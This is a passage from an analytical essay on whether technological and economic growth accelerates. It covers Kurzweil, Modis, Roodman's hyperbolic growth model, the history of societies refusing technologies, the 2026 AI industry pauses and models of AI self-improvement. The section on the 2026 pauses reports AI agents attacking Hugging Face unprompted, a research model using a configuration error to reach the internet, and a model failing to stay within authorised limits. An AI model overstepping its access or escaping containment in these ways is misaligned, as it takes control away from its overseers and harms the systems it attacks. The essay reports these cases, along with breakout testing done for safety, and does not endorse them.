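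His own forecast has not done very well either. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet, and his 2026 paper dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than he had predicted. He now expects the next milestone around 2050 instead of 2078. He also thinks the amount of change each milestone brings is at its peak and will soon decline. But he fitted the curve behind this forecast to thirteen milestones, and it peaks between the thirteenth and the fourteenth. The data therefore stop just before the peak, where *Sigmoids behaving badly* suggests such forecasts are least trustworthy.

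The 2026 list does count against Kurzweil's estimate, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), that the time between major changes in technology halves every decade. Modis dates nuclear energy and the transistor to 1949, the internet to 1995 and AI to 2023. If the gaps halved every decade, the 46-year gap that began in 1949 should have been followed by one of about two years, but the next gap was 28 years. Kurzweil could answer that Modis left out smartphones or some other major change, and nobody could prove him wrong without an agreed definition of a milestone.

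### Technologies that stalled

Transport is the most familiar exception to accelerating progress. In 1976 a Blackbird, an American reconnaissance aircraft, set an official speed record for crewed jets that still stands. Concorde began carrying passengers that same year at about twice the speed of sound. Airlines retired it in 2003, and passengers now fly at less than half its speed.

Someone born in the 1880s who died in the 1960s saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and computers. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent in those years. People born eighty years later have not obviously seen more change outside computing and communications.

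A technology can stall on one measure and improve on another. Satellites took over much of the Blackbird's work, and cars became much safer after they stopped getting much faster. Concorde was expensive to run, so its retirement does not mean engineers had forgotten how to build fast aircraft. These examples show that progress moves wherever it is useful and affordable, but not that overall progress accelerates.

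Kurzweil answers such cases by arguing that a new method takes over when an old one reaches its limits. His best evidence is a chart of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers that shows how much computing speed each provided per $1,000. Designers went from mechanical devices to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and speed per dollar kept rising through all five methods. In 2001 he expected integrated circuits to reach their limits by 2019 and a sixth method to replace them.

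Modis answers that a series of S-curves can form a larger S-curve. In his model, the small curves get longer until the large one reaches its midpoint, and then they get shorter again. If each generation of a product were shorter than the last, Kurzweil would see acceleration, whereas Modis would see a technology that is nearly exhausted. Neither conclusion follows from the shorter generations alone, because generations can also be short when a technology is new.

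Kurzweil's law is easier to refute when he applies it to computing than when he applies it to technology in general. For technology in general, he gives no deadline for a new method to arrive, so fifty years without faster airliners do not contradict him. A successor might still appear, or a supporter could count video calls as the successor. For computing, the law would be false if speed per dollar stayed flat for twenty years while people still wanted faster computers. This version is worth taking seriously, but it covers one technology over little more than a century, and the history of stone tools or the first mammals is not evidence for it.

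Kurzweil was similarly flexible in marking his own forecasts. In 2010, he judged that 89 of the 108 predictions in his 1999 book were "entirely correct" by the end of 2009 and another 13 "essentially correct". He defended his prediction of displays built into eyeglasses by noting that some existed and that he had never said they would be common. John Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, complains that most of the predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable".

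### Growth that speeds up as the economy grows

Economic history avoids some of these problems because people can at least try to measure output and population. Economists are interested in a pattern in which a larger economy also grows at a higher percentage rate.

Suppose that output starts at 1 and that its annual growth rate is 0.1 per cent multiplied by its size. When output reaches 2 it grows at 0.2 per cent a year, and when it reaches 4 it grows at 0.4 per cent. The first doubling takes 500 years, the next 250 and the one after that 125. All the later doublings fit into the remaining 125 years, because 500 + 250 + 125 + … adds up to 1,000. In symbols, d*Y*/d*t* = 0.001*Y*², so *Y* = 1/(1 − *t*/1,000), and output becomes infinite in year 1,000. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. The table compares it with ordinary exponential growth:

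| Year | Growth rate rises with output | Constant growth of 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.65 |
| 750 | 4 | 2.12 |
| 875 | 8 | 2.40 |
| 1,000 | infinite | 2.72 |

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer explained why human history might have followed the faster pattern. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. The population's growth rate should then rise with its size. Critics in the discussion of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* acknowledge that this prediction fits estimates from a million years ago until about two centuries ago.

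Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes his account, in which the Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australia had hunters and gatherers, and the smaller island of Tasmania lacked even some Australian tools. He adds that Britain fell behind Europe after losing its land bridge around 5500 BCE. These cases fit his theory, but they are few, and the regions differed in much more than population. Vaesen and colleagues dispute the Tasmanian case.

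Hanson (2000) took the same long view to ask whether a longer history of growth could justify investors' hopes at a time when share prices were very high. He modelled history as a sequence of exponential "modes", each with its own constant growth rate. The main ones were hunting, farming and industry, and each grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. He cautiously inferred that another mode might follow in which the economy doubled in days.

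Hanson's and Kremer's models both allow explosive growth in the future. In Kremer's model, growth accelerates continuously, so a long enough record would show the next acceleration coming. In Hanson's, growth is steady for centuries or longer and then changes rapidly. A forecast of the next growth mode rests on two earlier transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, which is very little evidence for a rule.

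### Roodman's model

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) studied the growth of human society over many millennia for the funder Open Philanthropy. His model allows for random shocks, such as plagues and wars, and he estimates from the data how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy, *Y*. If the growth rate is proportional to *Y* raised to the power *B*, then *B* = 0 gives ordinary exponential growth and *B* = 1 gives the pattern in the example above.

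Roodman estimates that *B* has been about 0.55 since 10,000 BCE. With the same starting point as in the example, the first doubling would take 576 years, and each later one would take 68 per cent as long as the last. Output would become infinite after about 1,800 years instead of 1,000. It would eventually become infinite with any value of *B* above zero.

Roodman's model, when fitted to the real data, gives a near certainty of an explosion, with a median year of 2047. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports a more concrete result, a 50 per cent chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2043.

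In the newest version of the paper, Roodman (2026) reports that most historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. This fit is too close, because only about a fifth of observations should fall in that range if the model describes the randomness of history correctly. Recorded history is smoother than the model predicts, perhaps partly because scholars fill the gaps between ancient estimates with smooth growth.

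### Garfinkel's critique of the ancient data

The figures for early population and output are mostly reconstructions. Roodman's essay for Open Philanthropy says scholars have formed only "rough ideas" of them, with help from sources such as the censuses of ancient China and Rome. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that these estimates are too unreliable to show that growth accelerated steadily over thousands of years. He thinks they fit at least as well with long periods of slow growth and a few separate jumps.

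Small errors in estimates of past output can greatly change the calculated growth rate. Suppose scholars estimate that output rose from 1 to 1.2 over a thousand years, and each figure could be wrong by 20 per cent. The growth rate could then be anything from −0.02 to +0.06 per cent a year. With errors of this size, nobody could tell whether growth was speeding up from one millennium to the next.

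Different studies also use the same estimates. Hanson relied mainly on figures from the economist Brad DeLong. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also uses DeLong's figures, and finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy. Because this finding is based on the same figures, it does not independently confirm a pattern in them.

Garfinkel concentrated on rejecting *B* = 1, Kremer's version, but Roodman points out in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that growth still accelerates to infinity if *B* is anywhere above zero. He is right about the mathematics, but a single jump in the growth rate can also produce a positive *B*. If the economy grew by 0.05 per cent a year until 1800 and by 3 per cent afterwards, it would have been larger in the fast period, so a curve fitted to the whole record would give a positive *B*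 even though the growth rate was constant before and after the jump.

In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems fair, since growth is much faster than it was in the Stone Age, but the evidence does not establish whether it sped up continuously.

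### Why the acceleration stopped

Slate Star Codex's *1960* describes how the world economy's doubling time fell until around 1960 and then stopped falling. If the trend had continued, the doubling time would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century. Von Foerster's population curve reaches infinity this year, but the actual population is a little over eight billion. The main explanation for the change is that better technology no longer led to more people. Until about 1800, most people lived near subsistence, so extra food allowed more children to survive. As countries became richer, parents had fewer children and output per person rose instead.

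According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the most plausible theories also explain why growth has not increased since 1880. New ideas become harder to find, so even a constant growth rate requires an exponentially growing number of researchers. Kremer's acceleration also requires that higher output increase the number of people having ideas.

Some economists and forecasters expect AI to restore that link, because a richer society could spend its extra output on computers that run more copies of AI researchers, even if it does not have more children.

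The old feedback, in which output pays for more researchers who raise output further, could return without causing an explosion if problems became harder too quickly. Suppose that each doubling of output pays for twice as many AI researchers and makes the next doubling 1.5 times as hard. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the next takes 15, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 80 years. But if each doubling makes the next three times as hard, each takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, and growth slows down.

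### Harder ideas and sudden jumps

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, contains the best-known measurements of how much harder research becomes. For computer chips, they divided the growth in transistors per chip by companies' research effort. The eighteenfold fall in research productivity that Thorstad cites comes from this calculation.

If chip companies had kept their research effort at the 1971 level, doubling the number of transistors on a chip, which took two years at the start, would have taken about 36 years by 2014. To keep the doubling time at two years, they had to increase their research effort by nearly 7 per cent a year. Another century of growth at that rate would require a thousand times as many researchers, which is possible only if machines do most of the research.

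These figures support Kurzweil's observation that society devotes more resources to a technology as it becomes more useful. But they are evidence against the idea that technology accelerates by itself. In chips, where he finds his best evidence, an enormous increase in effort produced steady exponential growth but did not raise the growth rate.

Smooth trends can also hide sudden jumps. In a separate survey, AI Impacts searched the history of technology for discontinuities and measured each in years of progress at the previous rate. It found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once on at least one metric, and another 53 that were smaller or less certain. The first nuclear weapons were among the ten, because they released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive.

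The survey shows that large jumps happen but are unusual. It cannot be used to estimate the chance of one in AI, because the researchers searched for jumps rather than sampling technologies at random. A jump on one measure may also have little effect on the world. The *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship that is one of the ten jumps, was far larger than any earlier ship but failed commercially.

### What a fitted curve can show about necessity

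A curve that has fitted the past is a reason to expect the trend to continue while its causes persist, but it does not show that they must persist. Modis, who criticises Kurzweil for extending curves too confidently, sometimes makes the same mistake. He found that American road deaths stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year from the mid-1920s, although the number of cars kept growing. He concluded that society maintains this level without knowing it, and that if Ralph Nader had not campaigned for safer cars in the 1960s, someone else would have.

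The rate then fell, which Modis attributes to people flying instead of driving. But that does not easily explain why deaths per mile driven also fell steeply. Airbags, better roads and breath tests are more likely causes. The death rate had looked like a law of society for half a century, but it changed when people built safer cars and roads.

Modis's forecast for AIDS was more successful. He fitted an S-curve to data up to 1988 and predicted that the disease would level off at 2.3 per cent of American deaths. Its share was close to that by 1995, when others were predicting catastrophe. Deaths then declined as effective drugs arrived, which nobody could have predicted from the curve. A forecast can therefore be accurate for several years without being evidence that the outcome was unavoidable.

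Roodman's phrase "all but inevitable" describes what his equation implies. Once the fitted value of *B* is above zero, the equation makes lasting steady growth almost impossible, so its result would be nearly the same whether or not the real economy could level off. Someone who thinks the equation has a one in ten chance of continuing to hold should put the chance of an explosion from this cause at about one in ten.

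Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, calls the result implausible and does not treat the date as a prediction. He notes that the infinities disappear when the model includes natural resources that the economy can use up, and that an explosion can then end in a collapse. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

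## Whether societies can refuse or delay a powerful technology

A technological trend lasts only while people keep doing the work behind it, so one way to prevent an AI takeoff would be to stop developing AI. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, think people cannot do this. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where a barrier can delay the water but cannot stop it from reaching the bottom.

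This claim is hard to assess without a time limit, because any refusal that has worked so far might turn out to be only a long delay. But Barnett and colleagues offer a test for predicting when restraint will fail.

### The test and its cases

Barnett and colleagues argue that people can easily restrict a technology if a substitute works about as well and costs little more. Americans could nearly stop building nuclear power stations because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, so many countries built and kept them despite efforts to limit their spread. Barnett and colleagues conclude that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

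Nuclear weapons are the best example for those who argue that societies can refuse a powerful technology, but the history is mixed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and several other countries could build them but have chosen not to. Some of these countries rely on American protection, which partly substitutes for having their own weapons. Individual countries can therefore refuse even a uniquely powerful weapon, but the world as a whole has not given it up. The lack of a worldwide refusal matters more for AI, because a takeoff could begin in one country.

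The essay also mentions the Catholic monarchies that tried to control printing in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries and failed to stop the growth of Protestantism. But these rulers wanted to control what printers published, not to abolish the press, and Spain and Italy stayed overwhelmingly Catholic. The Ottoman Empire came closer to refusing the press. Its first press for books in Ottoman Turkish began publishing in 1729, more than 270 years after Gutenberg's Bible, although Jewish printers had worked in Constantinople since the 1490s. Historians disagree about how much official bans and weak demand each contributed to this delay.

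Britain restricted exports of textile machinery from the 1770s and did not fully lift its ban on machinery exports until 1843. But Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, emigrated in 1789 and rebuilt the spinning machinery in Rhode Island largely from memory. This is good evidence that a country can't keep a valuable technology to itself for long. We can learn little from it about whether a society can refuse a technology, because Britain was using the machines as fast as it could build them.

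American controls on encryption failed for a similar reason. In the 1990s the government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, a device that would have let officials read encrypted messages. Barnett and colleagues write that it also prosecuted developers, though in the best-known case it investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, for three years without charging him. By 2000 the government had relaxed most of the export controls. Anyone with a computer could copy PGP, whereas training the most capable AI models takes enormous data centres, which are much easier to find, although a thief could copy a finished model much as people copied PGP.

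Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but they argue that it would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. It may have been feasible for even less time. Scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, but nobody reported cloning a monkey by the same method until 2018. Technical difficulty may explain part of the restraint, so cloning is weak evidence for either side.

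### Biological weapons and the ozone layer

The essay does not discuss biological weapons, which are a harder case for its test. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, and a treaty banning the weapons came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly expanded its own programme, as President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Still, most countries appear to have kept to the ban for half a century.

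A defender of the test could say that the ban on biological weapons did not collapse because the weapons are unreliable, or because the great powers already had nuclear ones. Both explanations are plausible, but if the ban had collapsed, the same person could have said that a cheap weapon able to kill millions was bound to spread.

Another problem with the test is that whether a technology has a substitute depends partly on whether people decide to restrict it. For decades manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production, and they later agreed to end nearly all of it. Substitutes made this much easier, as the test predicts, but they were not ready for every use in 1987. Chemical companies developed many of them because they expected restrictions.

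| Technology | Close substitute when restrictions began? | Quick, overwhelming advantage? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes | No | Some countries stopped building, others continued |
| Nuclear weapons | No | Yes | Nine countries have them |
| Biological weapons | Disputed | Disputed | Most countries renounced them, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| Chlorofluorocarbons | Only for some uses | No | Production almost ended |
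| Human cloning | No | No | No confirmed births |

The test clearly predicts failure only for nuclear weapons. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Drago calls the essay's position unfalsifiable because a defender can always decide afterwards that an abandoned technology was not decisive. This is a fair criticism of how Barnett and colleagues use the test. But the test could be proved wrong if people judged the advantages and substitutes in advance. For example, it would be wrong if every capable country gave up a weapon that their own generals considered decisive and irreplaceable, and none went back to it for fifty years.

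### Steering instead of stopping

Luke Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI systems intended to serve individual users, so he, like Mechanize, has a commercial interest in this dispute. In his title, he compares the belief that technology is predestined to John Calvin's doctrine that God has already chosen who will be saved. He agrees that inventions depend on earlier ones but thinks people can choose which available inventions to develop first, just as they can make bigger shields without first making bigger arrows.

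Drago's main historical example is the wheel. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport, even though the Maya built paved causeways, one of them more than sixty miles long. A common explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He takes this as evidence that a society can know about a useful technology and leave it unused.

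The Spanish brought wheeled transport to Mexico, so its eventual arrival does not show that Mesoamericans would have adopted it on their own. Defenders of convergence can make their claim true by definition. *No True Scotland* points out that if "civilisation" means a society with certain technologies, all civilisations must have those technologies. It adds that societies without obvious hierarchies also built large canals, dams and monuments.

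Drago cites the Moon landings and renewable energy as modern examples of steering. Governments subsidised renewables long before they could compete with fossil fuels, and larger-scale production then made them cheaper. If a new technology costs three times as much as its rival, and each doubling of total production cuts its cost by 20 per cent, it will cost slightly less than the rival after five doublings. A subsidy that pays for those doublings can permanently change which technology people prefer.

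Drago hopes to do the same for AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, and for narrow systems such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If such tools were good enough, countries might get most of the benefits of AI without building machines that can do AI research by themselves, and could therefore avoid a takeoff.

The solar example works because the rival's costs stayed roughly the same. If the cost of fully autonomous AI also fell by 20 per cent with each doubling of production, and its production doubled as often, assistive AI would never catch up on cost. Drago also admits that his plan has a deadline, since workers who have already lost their incomes cannot pay for tools that would keep them employed. And his examples mostly show people speeding up a technology they wanted, as with subsidies for solar panels, which did not stop anyone from burning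 coal.

### Rare events and the path of invention

Other critics of the essay argue that history is too sensitive to rare events for its course to be fixed. In September 1983, Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. During the Cuban missile crisis, Vasili Arkhipov refused to agree to launch a nuclear torpedo from his submarine. If either man had acted differently, a nuclear war might have followed, and the development of computers might have stopped for a very long time.

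These cases count against the claim that a technology will arrive whatever happens, but less strongly against the weaker claim that it will arrive if civilisation survives. One country's effect on whether something is invented depends on how many others are trying. Suppose ten countries each have a 5 per cent chance a year of making some invention. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 40 per cent, and it falls only to 37 per cent if one country drops out. But if only one country is trying, its decision to stop reduces the chance to zero. With ten countries trying, a treaty that all ten obeyed would also reduce it to zero.

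Critics also mention movable type, which Chinese printers used centuries before Gutenberg. It had less effect in China, partly because a printer needed thousands of characters. The same invention can therefore have very different consequences in different places. A defender of convergence can reply that computers now handle Chinese and Latin scripts equally well, but reaching that point took most of a millennium.

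Multiple discovery is evidence that an invention was within reach at a certain time. It isn't evidence that the whole path to the invention was fixed, because earlier choices determine what comes within reach. For example, Nvidia developed its graphics chips largely for video games, and AI researchers later found them well suited to training neural networks. If people had cared less about video games, the computing power for GPT-4 might have arrived later.

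### Competition as the cause

A more careful form of technological determinism applies only where competition is strong. On this view, societies have many options when little is at stake, but when they face military or economic rivals, those that reject a powerful technology tend to lose ground to those that adopt it, whatever their citizens prefer.

Political theorists and historians have long proposed versions of this mechanism. Bertram, in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, argues that more advanced technology makes a state or culture more likely to survive conflict with others. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Precis* (2016) summarises the historian William McNeill's argument that markets and military force together caused the rapid technological development since about 1500.

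Suppose that 10 countries out of 100 adopt a new weapon. In each decade, a country with the weapon has a 1 per cent chance of being conquered, and a country without it has a 10 per cent chance. After 200 years, on average, about 8 of the adopters and 11 of the others would remain. The adopters' share of surviving countries would have risen from 10 to 43 per cent, even though no government had changed its decision about the weapon.

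Conquest is slow, but governments can foresee it and act sooner. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that stronger competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption.

This account explains the historical cases better than the availability of substitutes does. A country that stopped making chlorofluorocarbons gave its rivals little power over it, especially once they had promised to stop too. Soviet leaders could not be sure that the Americans had given up biological weapons, so they had a reason to cheat.

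The competition account also leaves more room for choice than the image of a stream in a valley, because agreements can weaken competition, though not the laws of physics, if each side can check that the other is complying. The account predicts that refusing alone will usually fail, but it doesn't predict the same for refusing together. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* observes that most scholars think society shapes technology, while prominent Americans describe AI as a force almost beyond control. If AI seems uncontrollable because of competition, both groups are partly right.

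### The AI pauses of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated research might speed up AI progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, but said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means for a slowdown, but did not call for an immediate one.

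Companies did slow down on their own that summer, for short periods. The main reason was an incident in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because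 the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. President Trump did not, and the Associated Press reported that he vowed later that month never to "stifle" AI.

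The longest announced delay came on 30 November, when Amodei revealed that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI systems may surpass people.

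Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay means much, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. Anthropic also released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But the article accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

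### From weeks of delay to refusal

These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition forces every company to go as fast as it can. Anthropic gave up time even though, according to Amodei, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (essay quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

A pause by one company can delay the most advanced AI only until a rival catches up. Suppose the leading company would reach some level of capability on 1 March and its closest rival on 1 May. If the leader pauses for six weeks, it reaches that level in mid-April, but if it pauses for six months, the rival gets there first, on 1 May. The extra four and a half months of pausing add only about two and a half weeks of delay. Fudan University describes a proposal that avoids this problem by having leading laboratories in several countries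 stop at the same time, with checks that they have stopped.

Rivals who learn from the leader may not catch up as quickly as this example implies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not copy or build on American progress. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to learn from, so the United States could probably slow down somewhat and keep its lead. This weakens the claim that competition rules out any slowdown, but if American companies stopped altogether, Chinese ones would eventually overtake them.

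None of the companies has tried to refuse AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing its development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that by racing to stay influential, Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence too, which adds to the pressure it gives as a reason for continuing.

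A joint refusal would need government involvement. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the same article, notes that competition law might treat an agreement between companies to slow down as an illegal cartel. It also reports that Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. Amodei now wants Congress to require some restraint, though his proposals would regulate the pace of AI rather than ban it.

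One of these proposals bears directly on takeoff. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable model to help develop its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If each generation of models takes six months to develop, a three-month wait lengthens the cycle by half. If AI systems cut the development time to one month, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long, and a company gets three generations a year instead of twelve.

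The rule would therefore slow AI development most when AI was improving itself fastest. Companies could still make some progress during the wait by using older models and human researchers, and the rule would not bind countries that rejected it. But if the main rivals obeyed it, they could make a takeoff much slower without refusing to build AI.

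## Whether AI that does AI research speeds itself up

Amodei's proposed waiting period would slow a feedback loop in which a company uses its best AI model to develop a better one, then uses that one to develop the next. The stronger this loop is, the more AI would speed up its own development. Researchers have recently begun to measure the loop's strength, though AI companies keep most of the data private.

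### The multiplication factor *k*

Yudkowsky describes the loop with the factor *k* from his nuclear reactor example, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. For AI, *k* is the average number of further improvements that the AI can make because of each earlier one. If all improvements are the same size, there are three cases:

- ***k* below one.** Each gain leads to a smaller one, and the total levels off.
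- ***k* slightly above one.** The gains grow, but slowly. With a *k* of 1.01, they take about 70 rounds to double in size, or nearly six years if each round lasts a month.
- ***k* far above one.** The gains grow very quickly. With a *k* of 2, they are about a thousand times as large after ten rounds.

AI can speed up research a great deal even when *k* is below one. A reactor with a *k* of 0.5 needs an outside source of neutrons to keep going, but it produces twice as many neutrons as the source alone. An AI with a *k* of 0.5 would double the pace of progress for as long as people kept contributing their own improvements.

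### How much effort each doubling needs

In practice, *k* would change as AI improved. A more capable AI does more research in a day, but the problems that remain are harder. A simple model defines capability as the amount of research that a fixed number of chips can do, so doubling it is like doubling the number of researchers. The model combines the two effects in a number *r*, which is how many times capability doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

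If AI does all the research and nobody adds any chips, each doubling of capability needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. But the AI also works twice as fast after each doubling, so each one takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last. The table shows the result if the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 3 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
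|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 | The same | 3 years | 10 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 7 years | 1,023 years |

Several critics of the intelligence explosion argue that AI research has diminishing returns. The blog Noahpinion summarises two versions of this argument. Ramez Naam thinks each increase in AI capability should speed up research by less than the one before. He also expects faster progress to require exponentially more computing power and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. They conclude from an economic model of AI self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

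Diminishing returns do not necessarily prevent acceleration, however. If *r* is 2, each doubling needs 41 per cent more effort than the last but still arrives sooner, because the AI doing the work is twice as productive. According to Bloom and colleagues' figures, research effort on computer chips doubled about every ten years and the number of transistors doubled every two. That implies an *r* of about 5, even though ideas became much harder to find. The rising effort needed makes an explosion less likely, but in this model progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice the effort of the last.

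### Limits from people and chips

The model assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, which is probably too generous. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses an equation from the economist Charles Jones that drops this assumption:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI, *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The number λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The faster new ideas become harder to find, the higher β is.

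If AI supplies all the labour, then *L* equals the amount of computing power, *C*, multiplied by *A*. The equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*^λ *A*^(1 + λ − β)

so with fixed computing power, growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. Doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers, which raises the pace of research by 62 per cent, but it also makes the next percentage gain 41 per cent harder. Overall, the growth rate rises by 15 per cent. If β were 0.9 instead, the growth rate would fall by 13 per cent with each doubling. The simpler model is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 1/*r*.

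A shortage of chips for experiments has the same effect as a low λ. AI researchers who share a fixed number of chips can think of more ideas than they can test. If doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of research by only 41 per cent, then λ is 0.5, and *r* must exceed 2, rather than 1, for progress to accelerate.

Ord points out that this model describes an explosion in efficiency, not intelligence. Companies would get far more AI researchers from the same chips, but the researchers would be no cleverer. He considers the model a kind of lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

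Work that people still have to do also limits progress, just as the slow stages that Vinding and Thorstad describe do. Such limits already reduce the gains from AI. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but sped up overall AI progress by only 15 to 20 per cent. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour that goes into better algorithms, which also depend on computing power for experiments. Better algorithms, in turn, account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data. If their share is 70 per cent and AI speeds up work on them by 25 per cent, overall progress speeds up by 17.5 per cent.

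### How short each round can become

The equations also assume that every small gain starts helping with research immediately. In reality, a developer has to finish an improvement before using it, so progress comes in rounds. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it can matter more than the size of the gains.

If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any fixed date, so capability can't become infinite by then. The rounds would have to get shorter fast enough for their total time to stay finite. Suppose round *n* takes 12/*n* months, so the first takes twelve months, the second six and the third four. A hundred rounds then take about five years, and the total time grows without limit as more rounds are added. But if round *n* takes 12/*n*² months, infinitely many rounds fit into less than twenty months.

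Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might redesign the software around itself in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to stop producing gains unless the slower loops also progress.

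He considers the following sequence plausible:

1. Human researchers produce steady exponential growth.
2. AI does more of the research and shortens each round, so the growth rate rises.
3. The rounds cannot get any shorter, and growth continues at a much higher but constant rate.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and growth slows down.

A minimum time for each round of research rules out the infinities in some of the equations, but not a fast takeoff. If each round took a month and doubled AI's capability, AI would become 4,096 times as capable every year.

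The choice of measure can also make a finite improvement look infinite. Suppose engineers measure an AI by how long it works between mistakes. If the AI stops making mistakes on one kind of task, this number goes to infinity, but the AI's reliability on that kind of task has only risen to 100 per cent. The AI might still lack the creativity or ability to learn that it would need to invent better AI.

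### Forecasts of AI research effort

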